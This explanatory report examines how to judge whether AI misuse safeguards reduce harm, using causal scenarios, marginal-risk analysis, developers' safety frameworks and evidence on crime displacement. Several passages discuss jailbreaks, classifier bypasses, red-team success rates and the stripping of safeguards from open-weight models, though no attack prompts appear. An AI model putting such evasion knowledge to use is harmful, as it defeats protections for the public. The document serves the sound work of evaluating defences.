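# Using causal scenarios to judge whether an AI safeguard will reduce misuse

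## Why blocking harmful requests is not the same as reducing misuse

General-purpose AI models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are useful to criminals for the same reasons they are useful to everyone else. A model that can find a flaw in a bank's software can help either the bank's engineers or a thief. In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) define misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which excludes accidents and incompetence. They acknowledge that people disagree about what counts as harmful, and consider only cases that large parts of society would condemn.

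A safeguard is a measure meant to stop people from using a model for harm. Developers commonly test one by sending the model harmful requests and counting how many it refuses. This count doesn't measure how much harm the safeguard prevents, because that depends on what people do after a refusal. Some give up, while others reword the request until it works or switch to a different model. Causal scenario analysis means writing out these responses step by step and comparing the world with the safeguard to the world without it, before deciding whether and how to release a model.

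### Safeguards and control over the model

Some safeguards change the model itself. Developers can filter dangerous material out of the text a model learns from, so that it never acquires the knowledge, or they can train the finished model to decline certain requests (refusal training). Other safeguards work outside the model. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) describe a set that they expect leading AI companies to use. Smaller automated systems called classifiers read each request and answer and block the harmful ones. The developer checks customers' identities, bans accounts that keep making suspicious requests, and reports the worst cases to the police. It also pays for reports of any bypass, meaning a way of getting the blocked help despite the safeguard, and retrains its systems daily to stop bypasses from working. A bypass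 that relies on the wording of a request is usually called a "jailbreak".

How well these measures work depends on who holds the model. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and users reach it over the internet. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) says the operator can still monitor, throttle, revoke, patch and retire a model released this way. An open-weight model is one whose parameters (the "weights", the numbers that training produces) anyone can download, run and modify. Its developer gives up all of those powers. Users retrain their copies, remove the safeguards and post the results for others to modify. Anderljung and Hazell note that removing a few lines of code was enough to disable the safety filter in early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. No one can recall the copies, so *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*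 (2026), a research agenda by scientists from several countries, treats open-weight misuse as a shared international problem. Filtering the training data holds up better than most safeguards after an open-weight release, because the model has learned less harmful material that a user could unlock. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of the evidence, calls the method promising for open-weight models but difficult to apply to very large datasets, where filtering is costly and makes errors.

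### The options in a release decision

A developer with a finished model can withhold it, restrict it to vetted users, release it in stages, or release it to everybody with or without safeguards. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, used several of these options within a few months of 2026. In the spring it judged Claude Mythos Preview too risky for general release because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access only to a vetted group of organisations, under the name Project Glasswing (The Indian Express, *Why, after warning over Mythos risk, Anthropic has launched a version*). On 9 June it released a successor in two forms. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). By October the company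 had merged its vetting schemes into three tiers of access for security professionals. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives the reason that the safeguards on its public models block most cybersecurity work, including defensive work.

In a staged release, developers widen access to a model gradually. An interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) suggests publishing research papers and the general architecture first, then offering hosted access, and releasing the weights last, once developers understand the model's safety better. Releasing the weights is the only one of these steps that developers can't undo if they have misjudged. If users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards in minutes, releasing it with safeguards can be nearly the same as releasing it without them.

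### Block rate, evasion cost and harm

Arguments about safeguards often confuse three quantities. The block rate is the share of harmful requests that a safeguard stops in a test. The evasion difficulty is the time, money and risk it takes for an attacker to get past the safeguard. The fall in harm is how much less damage people suffer with the safeguard than they would without it.

Anthropic's October programme came with an example of a block rate. The company tested Claude Opus 5.5 on a benchmark of ten multistage cyber operations, with five attempts at each. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), the safeguards for ordinary customers stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. The settings for vetted defenders stopped 46 and let four succeed. The settings for professional attack testers stopped none, and the model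 completed 34 of the 50. The block rate for the public was therefore 100 per cent, but about a third of those attempts would probably have failed without the safeguards. A run that ends at the first refusal also doesn't show what would happen if an attacker disguised the request and tried again.

When researchers let an attacker adapt, a filter can do very little. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports tests in which an adversary using fluently worded prompts got harmful answers from an undefended model in 74 per cent of attempts. Five of the seven safeguards tested left the success rate within the margin of error of that figure, and only a dedicated guard model cut it substantially, to 3 per cent. The study measures the success rate separately from the block rate because a prompt that passes a filter may still fail to produce a harmful answer. The AI grader refused to score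 240 of some 8,000 answers, and counting those refusals as failed attacks would have understated the attacker's success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for each defence.

The effort needed to evade a safeguard comes closer to what an attacker experiences. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) reports that testers spent more than 1,000 hours before the model's launch without finding a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Clymer and colleagues propose a finer measure. They would hire testers to try to get a fixed set of harmful requests fulfilled, then plot the number each tester got fulfilled against the hours spent. Whenever the developer would have banned a tester's account, they would add the time it takes to get a new one. The 1,000 hours of failed attempts are good evidence that a universal jailbreak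 of Fable 5 was hard to find in June 2026, but they don't show whether a narrower technique would work for a particular crime, or whether the criminal needed Fable 5 at all.

On 12 June the US government placed export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic suspended access and trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. Yet the company's own tests showed that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, so an attacker whom the classifier stopped would have lost very little. Anthropic had an obvious interest in finding the bypass minor, but outsiders could test the models it named. In biology, by contrast, Anthropic reports that Fable 5 could give a malicious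 user capabilities that the user "could not find anywhere else". A classifier with the same block rate would prevent far more harm there, because the marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what existing tools already make possible, is larger.

Suppose twenty fraudsters each want one convincing letter from a hosted model, and the developer adds a filter that blocks 95 per cent of such requests in tests. Each new wording takes a minute to try and has an independent 5 per cent chance of getting through, so a fraudster who keeps trying needs 20 attempts on average (1 divided by 0.05), or 20 minutes. If all of them keep trying until they succeed, or if another free model will write the letter at once, all twenty letters go out and the filter does not reduce harm. Now suppose instead that each fraudster gives up after ten attempts and has nowhere else to go. The chance that all ten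 fail is about 60 per cent (0.95 to the power of 10), so the same filter, with the same test score, prevents roughly twelve of the twenty frauds.

### The parts of a causal scenario

Developers can measure a safeguard's block rate before release and, with more effort, how hard it is to evade. They cannot directly observe how much it reduces harm, because they can never see both the world with the safeguard and the same world without it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes the evidence on how well safeguards work across real-world uses as limited. Analysts therefore have to reason about what would happen in the world they cannot observe. A causal scenario is a step-by-step account of what each group would do after a developer deploys a safeguard, and of the harm that would follow. It includes the actors, their aims and alternatives, the safeguard, each actor's response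 to it, the resulting harm, and the period covered.

A scenario should describe its actors narrowly, because a safeguard that stops one may only inconvenience another. Clymer and colleagues limit their example to novices with little or no relevant experience and less than \$30,000, and they count a project as an attempt only if such a person spends more than two weeks on it. A conclusion about these people would not apply to a state intelligence service. The scenario should also include people with no bad intentions, such as the security engineer whose legitimate request the filter blocks, and rival developers who may offer what this developer withholds.

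Analysts most easily overlook how a safeguard's effect changes over time. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), warns that after deployment people discover new ways round a safeguard and more of them start looking. Blocking a request can also become less valuable even if the safeguard doesn't change. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw from December 2021. A bypass that let a model discover the flaw then would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it. The same bypass today would rate zero on the company's draft severity scale, because every security scanner detects the flaw.

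Causal scenarios resemble threat scenarios, forecasts and scenario planning, but differ from each. A threat scenario traces a path from model to harm, in which the model explains a technique, a novice applies it, and people get hurt. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' safety policies, looks for such step-by-step pathways under the heading of risk modelling. A causal scenario needs a path of this kind, but the path alone leaves out how people react to a safeguard, so it can show that harm is possible but not that the safeguard prevents it. A forecast gives the probability of an outcome, such as a rise in fraud losses next year. It can be accurate even if the forecaster has no idea what a different release decision would have changed. In scenario planning, a method common in business and government, planners draw up several contrasting futures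 and check whether a strategy works in each. Those futures differ in many respects at once, whereas the two worlds of a causal scenario differ only in the safeguard and its consequences.

A safety case, by contrast, is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, takes this definition from a British defence standard. A causal scenario may supply one of the argument's premises. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, the top claim is that expected harm stays below a set threshold. It is supported by an "uplift model", a calculation of how far the difficulty of evading the safeguards deters attackers. A safety case doesn't need such a scenario if the developer can show that the model lacks the dangerous skill altogether, because attackers' responses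 to the safeguards then do not matter.

### Where the approach came from

The question of what attackers would do anyway became prominent in AI during a dispute about publication. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, but held back the larger versions for fear of mass-produced fake news and reviews, and released the model in stages. Critics answered that malicious actors would build their own, and two master's students at Brown University published a replica to make the point. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) broke the dispute down into causal factors. On the attackers' side, these are "counterfactual possession", meaning whether attackers would get the knowledge without the publication, and their capacity to absorb and apply it. Publication helps most those who are skilled enough to use a result but could not have discovered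 it. On the defenders' side, the main factors are whether a remedy exists and how easily it spreads. Software companies can patch a flaw in weeks, but there is no comparable fix for the habit of trusting a familiar voice on the telephone, which criminals had already exploited with synthetic speech. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing would worsen security in a significant fraction of AI cases.

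They also rejected the popular excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing. They argued that researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. A causal scenario has to include the other group's publication, since it changes what attackers can do. But their objection still matters when deciding whether to release, because if every developer treats the others' expected releases as a reason to release, all of them will.

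Anderljung and Hazell consider every point at which somebody could intervene, not only publication. Their "misuse chain" has three stages: an actor acquires the capabilities and carries out the misuse, the misuse causes harm, and others respond to the harm. *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, a shorter account of their argument, uses the example of pornographic deepfakes. A developer can stop its generator from producing them, a platform can keep them from spreading, and a court can punish the maker. Restrictions early in the chain tend to obstruct legitimate users as well, so Anderljung and Hazell prefer to intervene later where that is sufficient. They favour restricting capabilities when the possible harm is severe, when later measures are weak, or when the restriction can target misuse specifically. Judging a safeguard therefore also requires looking at the other steps in the chain. For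 example, the design of a toxin does not harm the public until someone obtains the ingredients and makes it.

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) sorts evidence about misuse into plausibility (whether the system can do the harmful task), performance (how well it does the task compared with other tools) and observed use (whether people use it that way). As a caution, Goldstein and Sastry cite a 2023 exercise in which MIT students got chatbots to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens. The result impressed policymakers, but the exercise didn't compare the chatbots with an ordinary search engine, and follow-up studies that did measure the difference had less clear-cut results. Observed use can also differ from what analysts expect. In the 1980s, American officials feared that public encryption code would help the Soviets break into US networks, but the threat that emerged was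 criminals using encryption to hide. Goldstein and Sastry deliberately set mitigations aside, so their three stages don't cover how attackers react to a safeguard.

The practice that grew out of this work has several names. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes that "risk modeling" has no universally accepted definition and that many people use it interchangeably with "threat modeling", and uses "risk pathway modeling" instead. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI includes scenario-based risk modelling among the steps that inform a decision to deploy. Other authors use the terms "uplift models" or "marginal-risk analysis". "Causal scenario" is not an established term, and it describes only the analyses that include what people do in response to the safeguard.

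## Choosing what to compare the release with

Nobody can observe both worlds of a causal scenario, so the analyst has to decide what the imagined one, called the baseline, should contain. In the baseline, the developer could have withheld the model or released it without the safeguard. The analyst can also include the models that other developers already offer, so as to attribute to the release only what it adds to them.

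### A worked example

Suppose a developer has a hosted model that can run convincing investment scams, and a filter that blocks most requests for them. The invented figures below are successful scams per year.

| | Model withheld | Released without the filter | Released with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No comparable model elsewhere | 100 | 500 | 200 |
| A rival offers an equal model, free and unfiltered | 500 | 500 | 500 |

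If no comparable model exists, the filter prevents 300 scams a year compared with an unfiltered release, so it looks effective. Compared with withholding the model, the filtered release adds 100 scams, so it looks harmful. If a rival's model is available, the fraudsters whom the filter stops use that model instead, and the filter looks useless. Many real cases fall in between. For example, if the rival's model appears halfway through the year, the filter prevents about 150 scams that year.

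Whether the filter contributed to the 100 extra scams from the release depends on what the developer would have done without a filter. A company under pressure to launch would have released the model anyway, in which case the filter prevented 300 scams. A more cautious company would have released the model only because the filter made the risk look acceptable. At that company the filter did lead to 100 extra scams, along with whatever good the model does for honest users. A safeguard should therefore be compared with what the developer would really have done without it. Outsiders often can't know this, and the developer may not want to admit it.

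Crime figures from after the release aren't enough to tell whether the filter worked either. With no rival, the developer would see scams rise from 100 to 200 and might conclude that the filter had failed, because no record would show the 500 scams that would have occurred after an unfiltered release.

### Marginal risk

The best-known method for this comparison came out of an argument about open-weight models. One side pointed out that these models could give accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, and the other replied that the same information was on the internet. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed that both sides ask about marginal risk, which in this case is the risk that open models add beyond closed models or older technology such as web search.

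Their method has six steps, which they applied to sexual images of real people made without consent. The analyst starts by naming the threat and the people behind it, in this case mostly individuals and online groups who target acquaintances or public figures. The second step covers the risk that exists without open models. People had long used Photoshop to make such images, and a Telegram bot had already produced more than 100,000 of them, depicting women. The third step covers existing defences, such as a nonprofit that coordinates the removal of images across platforms.

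The analyst asks what open models add only in the fourth step. In this case, the models let people without special skills make images of a particular person, and users can easily get round any guardrails. In the fifth step, the analyst asks how hard it would be to defend against this added risk. Many of these image generators can run on a phone, so nobody can stop them from spreading, but platforms can still act against versions tailored for abuse and against the images themselves. Finally, the analyst states the assumptions, such as that people will keep misusing existing models even if future ones have better safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was considerable.

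Kapoor and colleagues reached a different answer when they applied the same steps to tools that find security flaws automatically. They rated the marginal risk as low because attackers already had such tools, defenders could use AI too, and they knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models. In the sixth step, they stated their assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. That assumption looks much weaker now. In *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, OpenAI judged that its model Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra is not an open-weight model, so this doesn't measure what open models add, but it is a good reason to redo the 2024 analysis.

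Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their six steps and found the analysis incomplete in six of them. They judged those six insufficient to show that open models had increased the risk, but did not call them wrong. They also acknowledged that their own method doesn't weigh the risk of a release against its benefits and can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of. The method allows other baselines. For example, an analyst can compare an open release with a hosted one, but must then check how well the hosted model's safeguards work instead of assuming that closed models are safe.

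The idea spread quickly. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, summarised the six steps within about three months. A year later the big developers had written marginal risk into their safety rules, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey by their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum. Microsoft considered the uplift a model gives over currently available tools, including open-weight models. Amazon looked for a "material" uplift beyond public research and existing tools.

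Kapoor and colleagues compared a world that has a whole class of models with a world that lacks them. A company that applies the idea to its next release is instead asking what one model adds to a world that already has everyone else's, and almost any single model can look unimportant in that comparison.

### Meta's two frameworks

Meta, a major publisher of open-weight models, built its first framework around a strict version of this comparison. Meta (2025) listed catastrophic outcomes, such as the spread of known chemical weapons to people with little skill, and described threat scenarios that could lead to each. It set its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of these scenarios. According to the framework's glossary, a model reached the highest threshold if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model".

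Three days later the Center for AI Policy, in *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025), objected that the word "uniquely" was unclear. It asked whether Meta's model would still count if another company's model could also enable the attack, or if a small group of human experts could design the weapon themselves. The Center also thought the thresholds were too narrow, because a model had to have all the capabilities that a scenario required. A model that helped with a single important step would not trigger some of the mitigations.

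Under the glossary's definition, other companies' models count as alternatives, which has a troubling consequence. Suppose two companies release models that can each guide a novice through making the same weapon. Neither model uniquely enables the attack, because the attack could happen without it, even though the attack could not happen if neither model were available. Meta had a lower threshold for models that gave "significant uplift", but this might not catch the second model either. Meta defined uplift studies as comparisons with a control group that has textbooks, the internet and existing AI models. If the control group already has the first company's model, the second provides no uplift.

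On 7 April 2026 Meta replaced this document with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. The table shows the changes to the parts on baselines and release.

| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would uniquely enable a scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. Stop development. | Continued development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. Develop with mitigations. |
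| High | The model gives significant uplift but does not enable a scenario. Do not release. | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario. Deploy with mitigations. |
| Moderate | No significant uplift. Release. | The model could not substantially contribute to a scenario. Deploy. |
| Outcomes that count as "net new" | Nobody can currently achieve them with existing tools and resources. | Nobody can currently achieve them with existing tools and resources but without general-purpose AI. |
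| Control group in uplift studies | Textbooks, the internet, existing AI models | Unchanged |

To "substantially contribute" means to be "a material factor" in the outcome, which is a much weaker requirement than being indispensable. Both of the weapon-making models in the example could now qualify, since each can be a material factor in an attack even if the other would have worked just as well. Meta still uses the older phrase in one half of the Critical threshold, though it has dropped the glossary's sentence about "this particular model".

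While Meta made it easier for a model to reach the upper thresholds, it softened the consequences of reaching them. A Critical rating no longer means "stop", and a High rating no longer means "do not release". Part of this change is only in wording, because the 2025 document already called for reducing the risk of such models to moderate levels, but the new version openly makes the outcome depend on whether the safeguards are good enough. For biological weapons, Meta's illustrative standard is that the model should refuse or answer safely at least 80 per cent of the time on a set of dangerous requests, and at least 40 per cent of the time when testers use typical methods of attack. A model could therefore meet the standard while giving unsafe answers to 60 per cent of the requests that use those methods, though Meta says it may demand more where the risk is greater.

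The change to "net new" matters most for the baseline. Meta uses this criterion to decide which outcomes the framework covers. Under the 2025 wording, an outcome could drop out of the framework once any company's model had made it achievable. Now the comparison is with a world that has no general-purpose AI, so other companies' releases can't remove an outcome. But the control group in an uplift study still has existing AI models. If Meta builds a model that only matches one already on the market, the outcome stays in the framework even though the uplift study shows no effect. Meta's reviewers would then have to decide whether a model can be a material factor in an attack without giving any measurable uplift.

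### When small increases add up

The example of the two weapon-making models is an extreme case of a more general objection, which the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep". Many models may each add too little risk to cross a threshold but together add a great deal. Suppose a rule allows each new model to raise the yearly risk of some attack by up to 10 per cent over its current level. If ten developers each release one model and use the full allowance, the risk rises to about 2.6 times its starting level (1.1 to the power of 10). Every developer has followed the rule, and none is responsible for the total. A careless company makes this worse, because its release raises the level from which all the others measure.

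One remedy is to fix the baseline at a date. If the rule allowed 10 per cent over the original level, the first developer would use up the allowance and the second would need safeguards strong enough that its model added nothing. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* asks whether a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example of a baseline for novel weapons. The choice of year matters because a model that only matched the best chatbots of 2023 would add nothing by Anthropic's date but might add a good deal by OpenAI's.

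The Frontier Model Forum sees two drawbacks in using a fixed date as the baseline. It could hold back a careful developer while others go ahead with weaker safeguards, and it ignores changes in the threat that have nothing to do with AI. A fixed date is useful for deciding when a model is dangerous enough to need safeguards. But withholding a model today does not remove the other tools attackers have gained since 2021, so an analyst estimating how many attacks the safeguards will prevent has to look at what attackers can use now.

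The other remedy is to limit the total risk from all models. Someone would then have to measure that total and divide the allowance among developers, which no company can do alone. Anthropic was previously committed to reducing the absolute risk from its own models to acceptable levels, whatever other developers did. Absolute risk is all the risk the models pose, not just what they add to the risk from other developers' models. If ten companies had such limits, the total risk could still be large, but it would be bounded.

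Anthropic gave up this commitment in its rewrite of February 2026. It argued that if one developer paused to add protections while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It now recommends standards for the whole industry, preferably with third parties judging whether developers meet them, but says it cannot promise to follow them unilaterally. The problem is real, but the argument also suits a company that wants to keep releasing models. Shevlane and Dafoe's objection to the excuse that others will publish anyway applies here.

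### What OpenAI and Anthropic say about rivals' releases

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, its main set of safety rules, saying it may adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Google had a similar condition at the time, under which its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

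OpenAI's conditions prevent it from quietly weakening its safeguards, but they don't prevent risk creep. The test of overall risk counts only the risk added to a baseline that already includes the rival's model. If every company adopted the same clause, each could keep its safeguards only slightly stronger than those of the least careful competitor.

The clause may not last. In May, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, alongside the newer document with the 2021 baseline. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework by August. On 1 September, OpenAI was still using the existing version to rate Astra.

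Anthropic's current policy, in force since 8 July 2026, allows the company to argue from marginal risk under certain conditions. Every three to six months, the company publishes a risk report that must assess the absolute risk remaining after safeguards. It promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to what competitors offer. If industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic partly relies on the marginal-risk argument to go ahead, it must also explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must approve the report along with the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy.

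GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes these reports as a way for the company to signal its view of the risk from the industry as a whole. The reports also make named people answerable for using the marginal argument, which addresses part of the accumulation objection. But the policy sets no level of total risk above which the argument is unacceptable.

An appendix covers competition over "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its competitors with highly capable models can make such an argument, it will delay until it matches or exceeds their protections. Neither promise applies when a competitor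 with weak safeguards is close behind, which is when it is most tempting to justify a release by pointing to the competitor. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but it doesn't commit to it.

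## How attackers respond: giving up, paying the cost, or going elsewhere

In the worked example with a free rival model, every fraudster whom the filter stopped switched to the rival immediately, at no loss. This is the least favorable assumption for the safeguard, and it suits a developer who would rather not build one. People who lose their usual method do sometimes behave this way. Criminologists call this displacement and economists call it substitution, and both have measured it in street crime, terrorism and drug use. Their results vary so much from case to case that assuming all attackers will switch is no safer a default than assuming they will all stop.

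### The possible responses

A fraudster who asks a model to write investment scams and meets a refusal has roughly six options.

| Response | What the fraudster does | Effect on harm |
|---|---|---|
| Give up | Drops the fraud | The harm does not happen |
| Delay | Waits for a new model, or for somebody to publish a bypass | The harm comes later, and banks have time to prepare |
| Look for a bypass | Rewords the request until the model complies | The harm happens, but each scam takes longer |
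| Buy or copy a bypass | Uses a technique that somebody else found | The harm happens at little extra cost |
| Substitute | Uses another model, an old template or a hired writer | Depends on how good the substitute is |
| Change the target | Sends cruder letters to people who are easier to fool, or turns to another crime | Other people suffer, perhaps less and perhaps more |

An opportunistic attacker misuses a model only if it is easy. After a refusal, their next step depends mostly on what is already within reach, such as a second chatbot open in another tab or a bypass that a friend has shared. A determined attacker has the skill, money or motive to look for a bypass or a substitute, so a single refusal is unlikely to stop them. They weigh the effort and expense of evading the safeguard against the price and quality of the substitutes, and give up only when either option would take more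 than the crime is worth to them.

*The Evidence on Displacement*, a guide for police from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, makes much the same distinction between marginal offenders, who are more likely to stop than to switch, and career criminals, who are more likely to switch. The response also depends on motive. People who want money look for other ways to get it, and people with an addiction look for other ways to feed it, whereas those who act out of anger often stop once their situation changes. Even committed offenders lose time learning a new method, so a barrier that everybody eventually gets round can still prevent some crime.

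Copying a bypass can take far less effort than finding one. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, 2023) recounts that metal detectors at airports, which the United States introduced in 1973, kept hijackings low for several years. Then some hijackers turned to plastic guns, or to bottles of liquid that they said was flammable, and hijackings rose again between 1978 and 1981. *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism* (Sandler, 2003) points out that news reports let other groups adopt such tricks quickly and with no effort of their own. Likewise, the 1,000 hours that testers spent on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak measure the effort of discovering one, not of copying it. Once someone publishes a working jailbreak, others need only find and paste it, and misuse becomes easy again for opportunistic attackers. A developer that retrains its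 filters daily can't prevent the copying but can shorten the period in which copies work.

### The argument that attackers will use something else

People who consider a safeguard pointless often say that attackers will just use something else. That conclusion rests on four premises:

1. An adequate substitute exists.
2. The attacker knows of it and can use it.
3. Switching costs less than the attacker is willing to pay.
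4. Switching brings no greater chance of being caught.

An attacker for whom all four conditions hold has little reason to give up, but the conditions need not hold for everybody. Suppose a filter stops 100 fraudsters. An adequate substitute exists for 80 of them, 70 would know of one and be able to use it, 60 would spend the time and money it takes, and 90 would run no extra risk. If these conditions are statistically independent, only about 30 fraudsters switch (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.30), even though each condition holds for most of the group. The conditions are probably not independent, because a skilled fraudster tends to know the alternatives and to need less time and money to use them. If they overlap as much as possible, all 60 who would spend the time and money also meet the other three conditions, and 60 switch.

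Research on crime prevention suggests that attackers often don't go elsewhere when a crime becomes harder to commit. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of crime prevention measures. Many of the evaluations had checked for several kinds of movement, which gave 572 checks in all. There were signs that crime had moved in 26 per cent of the checks, and signs of the opposite effect in 27 per cent. In this opposite effect, called diffusion of benefits, crime also falls in places or against targets that the measure didn't cover. Thirteen of the studies had enough data to compare the increase in crime nearby with the reduction the measure had achieved. Where crime had moved to nearby areas, the increase tended to be smaller than the reduction.

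These percentages are based on counts of findings rather than crimes, so they don't measure the share of offenders who switch. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing calls them a general guide, since the reviewers recorded only whether the evidence was consistent with displacement. They are also a weak guide to AI. Nearly half of the checks were for movement to another place. Only 49 were for a change of tactics, the closest equivalent to changing models, and 11 of those found it. Switching is also easier for a chatbot user, who only has to open another website, than for a burglar, who has to travel and learn new streets. Evaluators can also miss displacement when offenders move to another jurisdiction or take up something hard to detect, such as internet fraud, the Center's example. The review is good evidence that displacement is not inevitable, but it doesn't supply a rate to use in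 a scenario about AI.

### An adequate substitute

Hijackers in the 1970s could switch to several other kinds of attack. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) analysed quarterly figures on transnational terrorism from 1968 to 1988 using a vector autoregression, a statistical model that tracks several kinds of attack together and can show whether one rises as another falls. Sandler reports that they estimated metal detectors led to 14 fewer hijackings per quarter, but almost 12 more hostage-takings of other kinds and 7 more assassinations. By these estimates, terrorists added more attacks than they dropped. Fortifying American embassies in 1976 had a similar side effect. Attacks on US diplomatic targets fell from about eight a quarter to just over three, but assassins killed more diplomats and soldiers outside the secured compounds.

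The substitutes were adequate because they served the same purposes. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler observe that a kidnapping, like a hijacking, can bring in a ransom, free prisoners and attract the world's press. Kidnappings in that decade also caused more casualties than hijackings, so sparing people from hijackings may have led to greater harm to others.

How far the detectors backfired is less certain than the estimates suggest. CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice website, summarises a systematic review that also found that other attacks increased by about 6.8 per period after airports tightened security. But when the reviewers counted hijackings and other attacks together, they found no statistically significant change. Hsu and Apel (2015), in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, examined only groups that had attacked aviation before airports installed detectors, and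 found a mixture of displacement and diffusion across types of attack, target and weapon. Airports around the world installed detectors at about the same time, so researchers had no comparable set of unprotected airports, and something else could have increased kidnappings in those years.

Whether an attacker can find an adequate substitute for an AI model depends on the task. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, found that web searches and open-weight models without safeguards were enough to solve most of the harmful tasks in existing safety tests. For tasks like those, a refusal stops only people who don't look elsewhere. They then built a harder test. From 4,800 candidate questions, they kept 50 on biology and some on cybersecurity that strong models could answer, safety-trained models refused, and weaker open-weight models usually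 got wrong. An attacker who needed answers to these questions would do much worse with one of the weaker models.

Brown and colleagues removed the questions that the weaker models could answer, so those models fail this test by design. The test therefore shows that criminals have no adequate substitute for some tasks, but not how often they need to do those tasks. The number of such tasks shrinks whenever someone releases a better open-weight model.

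The adequacy of an attacker's alternative is also a matter of degree. Suppose a fraudster's old template fools one recipient in a hundred, and a letter written by the model would fool three. A filter that pushes the fraudster back to the template still prevents two-thirds of the losses, provided the fraudster sends the same number of letters.

### Knowing about the substitute and being willing to use it

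People may not take a substitute even when one is plainly available. The best-known evidence concerns suicide in Britain, where household gas once contained poisonous carbon monoxide, which suppliers gradually removed. *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (Clark and Mayhew, 1988) reports that annual suicides in England and Wales fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while they rose in most other European countries. Over the same period, suicides by gas fell from nearly 2,300, or 40 per cent of the total, to almost none. Total suicides fell by about 2,000, so if nothing else had changed, other methods would have replaced little more than a tenth of the gas deaths.

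Some groups switched to other methods more than others did. Kreitman (1976), in *The coal gas story*, found that suicides by other methods generally increased between 1960 and 1971, markedly in some groups. Gunnell, Middleton and Frankel (2000), in *Method availability and the prevention of suicide*, compared the trends by age and sex. Among women and younger men, a rise in fatal overdoses offset part of the fall in gas suicides. Among older men, overdoses rose only slightly, even though doctors prescribed the drugs involved to them more often than to younger men, so access to the substitute can't fully explain the difference. Gunnell and colleagues think switching also depends on whether the person finds the alternatives acceptable.

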